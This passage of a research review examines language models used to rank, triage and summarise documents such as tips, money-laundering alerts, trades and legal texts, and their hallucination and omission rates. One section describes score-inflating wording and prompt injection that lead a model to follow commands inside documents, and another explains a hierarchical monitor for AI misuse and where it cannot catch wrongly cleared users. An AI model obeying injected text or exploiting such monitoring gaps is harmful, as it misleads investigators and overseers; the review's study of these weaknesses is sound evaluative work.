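Instead of prompting a model, Gienapp and colleagues trained a small classifier for each topic. Each was a version of monoT5 trained on one assessor's judgements of 64 to 256 passages, so that it learned what that person counted as relevant. The classifiers' agreement with the human labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for the prompted models. Alpha runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.80. Larger models and models that reason before answering had no clear advantage. Changing the prompt changed one model's agreement by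 about 0.15.

These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The test has only about 211 judged passages per topic, and the agreement figures cover all of them, apparently including passages used for training. This matters most for the versions trained on 256 passages. The version trained on 64 still reached 0.81, and even if it had labelled all its training passages correctly, its agreement on the rest would be about 0.73, well above that of the best prompted model.

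This kind of classifier suits a long investigation or lawsuit with a stable question. Judging 128 examples at five minutes each takes about 11 hours. On average, one in eight of the researchers' training examples was relevant, or 16 in a set of 128, but a random 128 items from the imagined collection would most likely contain none. The team would need another way to find its first relevant examples.

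When Meng and colleagues used rerankers to judge rankings, each judge tended to rate its own rankings highest and those of models in its own family next. A vendor that evaluates its ranker with a closely related model may therefore get an overly favorable result.

### Overrating, missed documents and the wrong passages

The small models in Yu and colleagues' tests mostly erred by grading passages too high. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), they graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did and 5% to 12% lower. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade. More often they graded it marginally or moderately relevant, so a threshold at the lowest passing grade would let many irrelevant passages through.

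Models can underrate relevance as well as overrate it. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested models on Wikipedia articles that people had judged for relevance to 120 queries. Llama-3.1-8B marked 90% to 94% of the relevant articles as relevant, but it did the same for about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini accepted far fewer irrelevant articles but rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant ones.

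The table shows what these rates would mean for a review team. It applies each model's results on the 2009 queries to the earlier example, in which a first stage passes on 1,000 items, 80 of them relevant. The ranges reflect how highly search systems had ranked the irrelevant articles.

| Model | Relevant items kept, of 80 | False flags, of 920 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 481–644 | 10–13% |
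| GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 108–207 | 19–31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 95–178 | 20–32% |

Switching from Llama to GPT-4.1 mini would spare the team from reading hundreds of irrelevant items, but it would also lose 23 relevant ones. Judged by precision alone, the switch would look like a pure improvement.

Saha and colleagues also examined whether models base their relevance judgments on the right passages. The human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage in each article, so the researchers had Llama and GPT-4.1 mini copy out the relevant parts and measured how much these overlapped with the highlights. On the 2009 articles, Llama typically copied too much, returning more than half of the article in 81% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini was more selective, but about 40% of the text it copied was outside the human highlights, and it missed between a fifth and a third of the highlighted text.

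Precision tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A long witness statement with one important sentence is a similar case. Precision was also lower when the relevant text was scattered over several places. In one set-up, GPT-4.1 mini's precision was 0.50 for scattered text and 0.62 for a single passage. The models marked passages and judged articles in separate tasks, so the overlap cannot show which words led a model to call an article relevant. A passage that a model cites in support of its score may have had little to do with that score.

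### Judging a summary instead of the document

Some systems save computation by scoring a short summary of each document. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three TREC collections. GPT-4o wrote summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens (words or word fragments), then GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance from either the summary or the full text. The table gives each model's agreement with human assessors, who had read the full text, as Cohen's kappa for yes-or-no labels.

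| Judge and collection | Full text | 120-token summary | 80-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web passages 2019 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, web passages 2020 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, longer passages 2024 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Llama, web passages 2019 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Llama, web passages 2020 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Llama, longer passages 2024 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

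GPT-4o did as well with summaries as with full texts, while Llama's agreement fell sharply on the longer passages. Even those averaged only about 363 tokens, roughly a page or less, and the passages from 2019 and 2020 were so short that summarising them hardly reduced the text the judge had to process. The results therefore don't show how well GPT-4o would do with summaries of 30-page reports.

The labels also shifted, even though agreement stayed stable. On the 2024 collection, GPT-4o marked 21% of the full texts irrelevant but 26% of the summaries. This was closer to the human figure of 37%, so the change may have been an improvement on average. A team that set its threshold on full texts would still flag fewer items after switching to summaries. Yu and colleagues found that their small models also gave lower grades to shortened passages, even after another model had checked that the meaning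 was the same. In a queue that mixes summaries with full texts, the summarised items could rank lower for that reason alone.

Judging the 2024 collection from 80-token summaries took 42% less input than judging the full texts, but a model first had to read every text to summarise it. Using summaries therefore reduces total input only if a team searches the same summaries repeatedly.

### Money-laundering alerts

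Many alerts from banks' monitoring software are false. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could decide which alerts to dismiss, monitor or escalate to an investigator. Their two main datasets were synthetic. One contained 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records, and the other came from a simulator with laundering patterns built in. Where the data had dates, they trained on earlier alerts and tested on later ones.

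The study compared fixed rules, two older kinds of classifier and three versions of the language-model system. The first version received only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. The second also retrieved bank policies, customer details and similar past cases, and had to cite them. The third added counterfactual checks, which change or remove a fact and test whether the recommendation changes as it should. For example, if the model's stated reason for escalating is a payment to a high-risk company, removing that payment should weaken the case for escalation.

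| Method | Precision | Recall | Alerts escalated per 100 suspicious ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | 433 |
| Classifier using account statistics | 42% | 66% | 157 |
| Classifier using the transaction network | 46% | 71% | 154 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 194 |
| With retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 149 |
| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 142 |

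The last column is calculated from the other two. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the full system escalates 142 alerts in total, 75 of them suspicious. The language model alone did worse than both classifiers on precision and recall. Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement, and the checks added a little more.

The comparison doesn't isolate the model's judgement. Retrieval gave the model information that the first version lacked, including past cases from the training data. The counterfactual checks could use a separate scoring model trained on labelled alerts, so some of their benefit may have come from that model. The lead over the network classifier is modest, and the researchers give no margins of error. They also do not name the language models. They required the system to report calibrated confidence, but their results include no measure of calibration. They recommend running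 such a system silently alongside a bank's existing process before relying on it.

### Suspicious trades and their neighbours

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on market surveillance. The test used 900 trades generated from 225 synthetic scenarios, and half of the trades were manipulative. The scenarios covered five patterns, including wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create false activity, and spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them. Each model had to classify one marked trade at a time and could see up to four records on either side of it.

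| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 71% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 92% | 71% |
| Fixed rules | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% | 89% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here averaged over 45 combinations of pattern, difficulty and market rules. Claude Fable and Kimi K3 have almost the same F1 but would create very different workloads, since Kimi's figures imply that it flagged roughly six in ten of the innocent trades, while Claude Fable flagged about a quarter. At a realistic base rate, either model would overwhelm investigators with false alerts.

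Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat all four language models. It had the advantage of being trained on 900 labelled trades from other scenarios, while the language models got no examples. Patterns in the synthetic data may also have helped it. For instance, one type of manipulative trade always involved exactly 800 shares, and logistic regression detected that type perfectly. Some labels also depended on facts that the models were not given, such as where a trading period ended, so not every error reflects poor judgement.

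When any system shows a model an item in context, the model can mistake the surrounding items for evidence about that item. In tests with older models, Luo and colleagues found that monitors treated suspicious nearby trades as evidence about the marked trade. In a newer example, trader B bought 29 shares and then sold 39, while in the surrounding trades another trader, A, repeatedly bought and sold 300 shares. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek flagged B's purchase as wash trading, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable did not. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but one such flag could lead to B being investigated for A's conduct.

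The models also relied on names. When the researchers replaced account names that hinted at each trader's role with neutral ones, F1 fell by 8 to 18 points, although the trades were the same. A test that leaves such hints in the data will overstate how well a model can judge the trades themselves.

### Text that moves the score

The people who write the items in a collection often have an interest in how those items score. Even someone who knows nothing about language models can make a tip sound urgent to get a neighbour investigated, or describe a payment in dull terms to hide it.

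A model can also grade irrelevant text as relevant. Yu and colleagues added a sentence to passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. When the sentence only repeated the search query, Gemma gave most of the passages its highest grade, while Mistral and Qwen were much less affected. When the sentence answered the question in different words, the models rarely gave the top grade. An honest tip worded differently from the search could therefore score below an empty one that repeats the search terms.

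For irrelevant articles, Saha and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.26 and 0.28) between wording shared with the query and Llama's scores. They studied ordinary articles that search systems had already ranked highly, most of which probably shared words with the query. Their result suggests that shared wording does not explain most everyday errors, but it does not rule out an effect when someone chooses the words deliberately.

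A document may also contain instructions meant for the model. The model receives the reviewer's instructions and the document together as text, so it may follow a command in the document. This problem is known as prompt injection. Torres and colleagues name it as a risk for bank systems but report no test of it.

Even an ordinary explanation can influence a model's judgement. In another part of Luo and colleagues' study, models checked 128 orders that broke trading rules or exceeded the trader's resources. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when it was given only the order, the rules and the account, but 19 when it was also given the trader's reasons. When the researchers told it to check each of the trader's claims against the account, it approved 2. The other three models showed no clear effect from the explanations.

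Calibration offers limited protection because it describes how scores matched relevance in the items people checked. Once writers learn what gets a high score, a team has to check new items and redo the calibration.

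## How models summarise, and what they add

Reviewers often first read a summary of an item that a ranker has put near the top of the list. While a bad score only misplaces an item, a bad summary can attribute acts to real people when the item doesn't mention those acts. Researchers call such an unsupported statement a hallucination, and they call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it.

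### One pass, layers and retrieval

The simplest design gives the model the whole text and asks for a summary, so every word of the source is available while the model writes. ICE's tip summaries are probably made this way, since a web form is short. In its public benchmark, Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported statements, gives the model a typical instruction to use only the passage, infer nothing and stay under 20% of the passage's length. The design fails when the material is too long for one prompt, and it can't reveal a pattern that only appears across many separate items.

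Layered summarising handles both problems by summarising each item and then summarising the summaries. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses it to look for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests distinguishes them. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the process in February 2025:

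1. A model condenses each interaction, meaning a user's request and Claude's response, from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms. The report cites representative interactions.
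3. The model also assigns the report to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its prompt. The tier determines which reports go to people.
4. A staff member reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding whether to act.

The model also had instructions to flag harms not on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that way.

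Staff tested the first layer by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough to do so. A summary passed if it was "mostly" accurate, so some that passed had minor errors. If the other 4% are misleading, a report on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 such summaries. The model that writes the report never receives the originals, so it cannot identify which summaries are wrong. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable indicators" but give no figure for their reliability. When checking reports, staff opened the originals only if a report looked incriminating, so they could find false alarms but not reports that wrongly cleared someone.

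Combining the imagined collection's 100,000 item summaries in groups of 300 would produce 334 reports, and another round would reduce those to two. If each of the three rounds, including the one that produced the item summaries, has a 2% chance of distorting a given statement, about 6% of the statements that survive to the end will be wrong.

Retrieval followed by synthesis, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), starts from a question instead of a document. For example, an analyst asks who has been supplying forged passports, a search system finds matching passages, and a model writes an answer from them. Errors can start in the search as well as in the writing, because a model given the wrong passages may answer from its training data instead.

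Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight legal RAG systems on the EU's data-protection regulation and a civil code in French. When GPT-5 answered the data-protection questions, replacing BM25 with a neural search model called E5 raised the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 20% to 36%. With GPT-4, the same change lowered it from 31% to 20%, so a team can't choose the search system and the model separately. False-premise questions that lawyers wrote by hand also produced high error rates. An analyst could introduce a false premise by asking when a suspect sold the passports if no sale took place.

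### A tip and a flawed summary

Here is an invented tip:

> My cousin works at the garage on Mill Road. She thinks the owner, Daly, may have got a passport for a man last spring. Police arrested Daly's brother a few years ago, I don't know what for. I've seen four or five cars there after closing.

And here is a summary that reads well and is mostly wrong:

> An employee reports seeing Daly, who owns a garage on Mill Road, sell forged passports this spring. Daly has a previous arrest for document fraud and serves four or five customers a night.

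| In the summary | In the tip | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "this spring" | Last spring | Contradiction of the source |
| "for document fraud" | The writer doesn't know the reason | Invented detail |
| "Daly has a previous arrest" | The arrest was his brother's | Merged statements |
| "sell forged passports" | He "may have got a passport" for one man | Overstated certainty |
| "An employee reports seeing" | The employee's cousin reports what she thinks | Wrong attribution |
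| "four or five customers a night" | Four or five cars, with no word on why they were there | Unsupported inference |

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a finer classification, with ten categories for summaries of financial texts, including separate ones for confused dates, reversed negations and invented causes. In layered and retrieval designs, merged statements often combine material from different documents. Someone who checks only one of those documents will find part of the statement there and may accept the rest without checking it.

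An unsupported statement can still be true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two tests that researchers often confuse. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference text does not support every claim in it. It fails the correctness test only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. Suppose police records show that Daly was arrested for fraud. The summary would be right about the arrest by luck, but still unfaithful. A specialist who found the record would think it confirmed the tipster's report, although the tipster had not reported an arrest. Faithfulness is therefore the safer test for triage, even though it penalises some true statements.

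A faithful summary also has to preserve its source's mistakes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) covers models that correct or soften a false claim in a summary without noting the change, and its grading rules count such summaries as unfaithful. If a tipster insists on something absurd, the reviewer needs to know that to judge how far to believe the rest of the tip.

Models may invent content less often than they make small changes to real content. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) analysed 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds, 24% were changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were invented attributions. In a hand check of 25 suspect statements about Canadian case law, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found that about 12% presented minority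 opinions, non-binding text or case-specific reasoning as settled law. Errors like these are hard to notice without the source, because the person, the subject and most of the sentence are right.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually split a summary into claims, each a small statement that someone could check separately. "Daly has a previous arrest for document fraud" contains two: that he has an arrest, and that it was for document fraud. A model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, replacing "he" with a name. A person or another model, known as the judge, compares each claim with the source and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither. There are two ways to report the result:

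- claim-level faithfulness = supported claims / all claims
- summary-level faithfulness = summaries in which every claim has support / all summaries

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per summary. If 2% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, a summary of 20 claims has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim.

| Unsupported claims | 5 claims per summary | 20 claims | 50 claims |
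|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

At 2% and 20 claims, about 360 of the 1,089 flagged items in the imagined collection would have a summary with an unsupported statement.

Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of summaries with an error is somewhat lower than it would be if errors occurred independently. In Das and colleagues' test on data-protection law, the 149 answers from GPT-5 with BM25 contained 51 unsupported claims. If those claims had been spread independently, a little under 30% of the answers would have had at least one. The actual figure was 20%, because half of the flawed answers had more than one.

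The length of the answers also complicates comparisons between systems. These four come from the same test:

| Search system and model | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims, average | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5, Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5, Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

Mixtral's claims were three times as likely as GPT-5's to lack support, but it made a third as many, so its summary-level error rate (last column) is only slightly higher. A vendor can lower this rate just by making its summaries shorter.

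Splitting text into claims also introduces variation. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from articles. GPT-4o found an average of 22 per article and Gemma found 14. Two unsupported claims would be 9% of GPT-4o's total and 14% of Gemma's.

Judges also make many mistakes. In the cardiology study, an automatic checker raised 606 flags. Experts confirmed 284 as unsupported statements and rejected 235 as the checker's errors. The other 87 involved a different source or a different version of the guidelines. The researchers tested four set-ups, and the checker was right about 56% of the statements it flagged in all four and 26% of those it flagged in only one. In the check on Canadian law, 38% of the suspect statements were harmless framing, such as restating the question. The judge had penalised these statements because no source document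 contained them.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured error rate. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scored the same texts before and after a model had rewritten their unsupported claims. The rewriting lowered the error rate by 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. All three judges still ranked the original and repaired versions in the same order. As with relevance judgements, automatic judges may therefore be good enough for comparing systems, but an error rate is hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

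### Rates on short and long documents

The best-known public figures on hallucination in summaries come from Vectara's leaderboard. Each model summarises the same articles, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A summary that scores under 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so the published rate is a share of summaries, not of claims. Vectara sells the detector, but it lets outsiders see the prompt and the threshold.

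The original leaderboard used about 1,000 fairly short articles. In August 2025, Vectara (2025) listed Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8%. Late that year the company introduced a set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Rates were much higher on this set, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives rates on the new set, as of March, for models released in 2026. These figures are second-hand, and both companies have since released newer models.

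| Test | Judge | Date | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, original set | HHEM-2.1 | August 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.7%, o3-mini-high 0.8% |
| Vectara, new set | HHEM, commercial version | Late 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |
| Vectara, new set | HHEM | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.6% |
| FaithJudge | Language model with human-marked examples | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7%, o3-mini-high 12.5% |

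The last row comes from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara built FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors. FaithJudge covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on one test and 12.5% on the other. Both the tasks and the judge differed between the tests, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

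Part of the difference between short and long documents comes from the number of claims in their summaries. Suppose 0.2% of a model's claims are unsupported, whatever it summarises. A five-claim summary of a news story then has about a 1% chance of containing an unsupported claim, and a 50-claim summary of a contract has almost a 10% chance. Vectara limits summaries to a percentage of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries.

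The new articles were also harder. Vectara classed about half of them as complex, such as a processor's start-up instructions, and models made more errors on these than on simple ones. Long documents also contain more names, dates and conditions for a model to mix up. Models with strong reasoning abilities did surprisingly badly, perhaps because they draw more conclusions from a text, which Vectara's prompt forbids even when the conclusions are right.

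These rates leave out refusals, so a model that declines the hardest tenth of a collection will look more faithful than one that attempts everything. On the original leaderboard, Kimi K2 had a rate of 1.1% but summarised only 89.5% of the articles.

A tip line may get results closer to those for short articles, though people filling in web forms write less clearly than journalists. A compliance team that summarises long case files will probably get results closer to those for the new set. At a 10% error rate, about 109 of the 1,089 flagged items would have a summary with at least one unsupported statement, compared with about nine at 0.8%.

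### Summaries by people and by models

People make mistakes in summaries too, so a model's error rate should be compared with a human one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material ranged from Chinese novels to EU legal acts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

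Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored higher for faithfulness and amount of useful information, while those by GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. This may explain why some earlier studies that collected only overall preferences found models equal to people. On research papers, the human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third to 0.57 for the longest third.

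Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into claims and checked them with four automatic methods. When the evidence included both the source and the web, the share of supported claims was 4 to 13 points higher for people. They then repeated the check with only the source as evidence:

| Material | People | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84.3% | 78.0% | +6.3 |
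| Research papers, for general readers | 68.9% | 74.1% | −5.2 |
| Sets of news articles | 81.6% | 75.1% | +6.5 |
| Recorded scientific talks | 79.8% | 73.4% | +6.4 |
| EU legal acts | 85.0% | 78.7% | +6.3 |

The result reversed only for research papers, and people still lead on the other four kinds of material. People who explain science to the public add background that the paper left out, and a source-only check counts it as unsupported even when it is true. Such additions help a general reader, but the reader of an intelligence summary has to know which facts came from the source and which from the writer's own knowledge, so the source-only figures are the relevant ones for that use.

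These percentages are too low to be taken as the true share of supported claims. If a quarter of models' claims lacked support, nearly every 20-claim summary would contain an error, but Vectara's detector finds errors in only about a tenth of summaries. GPT-5.4 split the text into claims and judged them in all four methods, and it probably rejected many claims that a careful person would accept. The comparison can still be fair if GPT-5.4 was equally strict with humans and models. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, which makes the human lead more convincing, since any bias toward its own output would have reduced that lead.

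The study may also overstate how well people would do in practice. The researchers commissioned 120 new human summaries in case the models had seen the existing ones in training, and the human advantage in faithfulness grew. Each writer had up to two hours per document. At that pace, summarising the imagined collection would take up to 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for a hundred people, so without a model most of the documents would realistically go unsummarised.

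Asking the models to check their drafts against the source helped a little, reducing the share of comparisons that people won on faithfulness from 68% to 64%.

Liu and colleagues also had each of the five models write an abstract of the researchers' paper, and they found eight errors, with at least one in each abstract. GPT named Claude as the model closest to people, but the closest was GPT. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and Gemini changed the name of a checking method from FaStFact to FactCheck. Qwen made up a range of figures and attributed it to a single method.

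One of the eight is doubtful. Gemini wrote that letting models judge their own summaries mainly inflates their scores for information and faithfulness. The researchers marked this as wrong and said the right answer was coherence and conciseness. But in their results, self-judging narrowed the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. If researchers can misjudge a summary of their own paper, paid annotators judging summaries of news articles will surely misjudge some too.

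### Human labels that miss small errors

Developers test automatic judges against human labels, usually one verdict per summary. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators instead judge by overall impression and pass a summary that is mostly right.

They had five small open models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. For each summary they calculated the lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and the average score. For a ten-sentence summary with one error, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.9. The average matched the human labels better than the lowest score did for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The differences were modest. On the largest collection, the best judge's average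 scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human labels, compared with 0.39 for its lowest scores.

For more direct evidence, the researchers had a human reviewer read sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled "faithful". The reviewer agreed with the models on 61 of 78 sentences. Agreement was highest for HaluEval, at 24 of 27. The "faithful" summaries in HaluEval are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, so those errors are better evidence about the quality of the references than about annotators' habits.

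Another test avoids this problem because people had labelled each sentence separately. Zhang and colleagues split the sentences into smaller claims and had the five models check them. All five models rejected the same claim in 14% of the sentences that people had accepted in one collection, and in 10% in the other. The researchers read ten of these cases from each collection and confirmed the error in four from the first and five from the second. In one case, "the ayes have it" had become unanimous support. In another, a recommendation that a city provide land for housing had become a statement that it would.

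These figures imply that roughly one in twenty approved sentences contains an error that people missed, although with only 20 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Including errors that some of the models missed would raise it. The models could not replace people, because even when all the models agreed, they were wrong in 11 of the 20 cases.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries and picked out cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 of these cases, reading the models' objections before deciding. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. Correcting the labels raised Gemini's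 accuracy on the first collection from 88% to 96%.

The reviewers saw the models' explanations and the exact words each model flagged. This makes real errors easier to find but also makes weak objections more persuasive. The study had no group that reviewed the same cases without the explanations. When the two reviewers could not agree, a majority vote decided the label, and two of the five votes came from the models.

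The reviewers overruled GPT-5 Mini in 18 of the 19 cases where it alone judged a summary faithful, so they were not simply deferring to the models. But Atasoy and colleagues re-examined only disagreements. If the original label and both models had passed the same faulty summary, the error stayed in the benchmark, and passing that summary counted as a correct answer.

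## What summaries leave out

A summary can pass a strict faithfulness check and still mislead. Here is another summary of the invented tip about Daly: "Daly, who owns a garage on Mill Road, may have got a passport for a man last spring." The tip supports every word, but the summary leaves out that the writer heard the story from a cousin, who only thinks it happened.

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the summary points to them. A reader who doubts a statement can look for it in the source. But finding an omission takes longer than reading the source without a summary, because the reader has to read the whole source, decide what matters and then check whether the summary includes it.

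In medicine, omissions may also be more common than unsupported statements. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts in which clinicians marked 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. The gap was narrower in another evaluation they cite, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

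### Salience and coverage

An omission is a fact that belongs in a summary but is missing from it. To find one, a reviewer has to judge separately whether a fact belongs in the summary (salience) and whether the summary includes it (coverage).

| In the tip | Salient to a passport inquiry? | Covered by the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Daly may have got a passport for a man | Yes | Yes |
| The story comes from the writer's cousin | Yes | No |
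| Police arrested Daly's brother, reason unknown | Perhaps | No |
| Four or five cars are there after closing | Probably not | No |

Which details matter depends on the reader's question. For detectives looking for stolen cars, the last row could be the most useful part of the tip. A model that summarises tips as they arrive has no information about who will read them later or why.

Language models have struggled to identify what a text leaves out, even in a simple test. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. Three models were also asked to find foreign lines inserted into poems. They scored about 99% on that task, compared with 30% to 74% when identifying lines missing from poems.

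Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing lines because the attention mechanism relates each word to the others in the prompt, and a missing line leaves nothing to relate to. Scores rose by an average of 36% when the researchers put a marker in each gap. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for a single lost detail. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But summaries are harder to check than copies with lines removed, because they also reword what they keep.

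### The start and the middle

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. The researchers split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary's meaning matched each third. In 5.9% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle.

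GPT-4o mini also labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.9% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. Omissions alone can change the label. In one mixed review, a tablet's owner called it fun and useful for the price, and said they still enjoyed it most of the time. GPT-3.5's summary dropped both remarks and kept the complaints about storage, connection and battery. Everything in the summary was true to the review, but the label changed from neutral to negative.

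The models were GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. Some of the label changes may be mistakes by GPT-4o mini, and nobody tested whether readers made different decisions. The remedies had side effects. Summarising each third separately brought one model's summaries closer to the source as a whole, but the share of summaries that favoured the start rose from 7% to 15%. Because this method gives each third about the same space, the increase raises doubts about the measure.

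Summaries often represent the middle of a long input worst. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) studied 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, from both the original languages and the official English translation, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

The researchers measured whose contributions the summaries kept by having another model read each one and reconstruct what the summary attributed to each speaker. They then scored how closely each reconstruction matched the real speech. A speaker left out of the summary scored near 0, and attributing a speaker's position to someone else also lowered the score. Three human experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96% of their verdicts were favourable.

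With a single prompt, the two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller, represented the last speakers best and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias, and GPT-5's scores fell.

The researchers also tried layered summarising. In the two-layer version, a model summarises each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines the entries from all the speeches under each heading and uses the results to write the final summary. The table gives the scores that the study's statistical model implies for the first, middle and last speakers.

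| Model | Single prompt: first, middle, last | Two layers: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Layering made representation more even. With Haiku, though, this was mostly because the first speakers were represented less well, while those in the middle gained little. With Sonnet, the middle speakers gained more but were still represented less well than the first speakers. A simpler version, which combined the speech summaries directly, further increased Phi-4's and Gemma's bias toward the last speakers. So layering helps only if the layers are well designed, and people whose material happens to come first may be represented less well.

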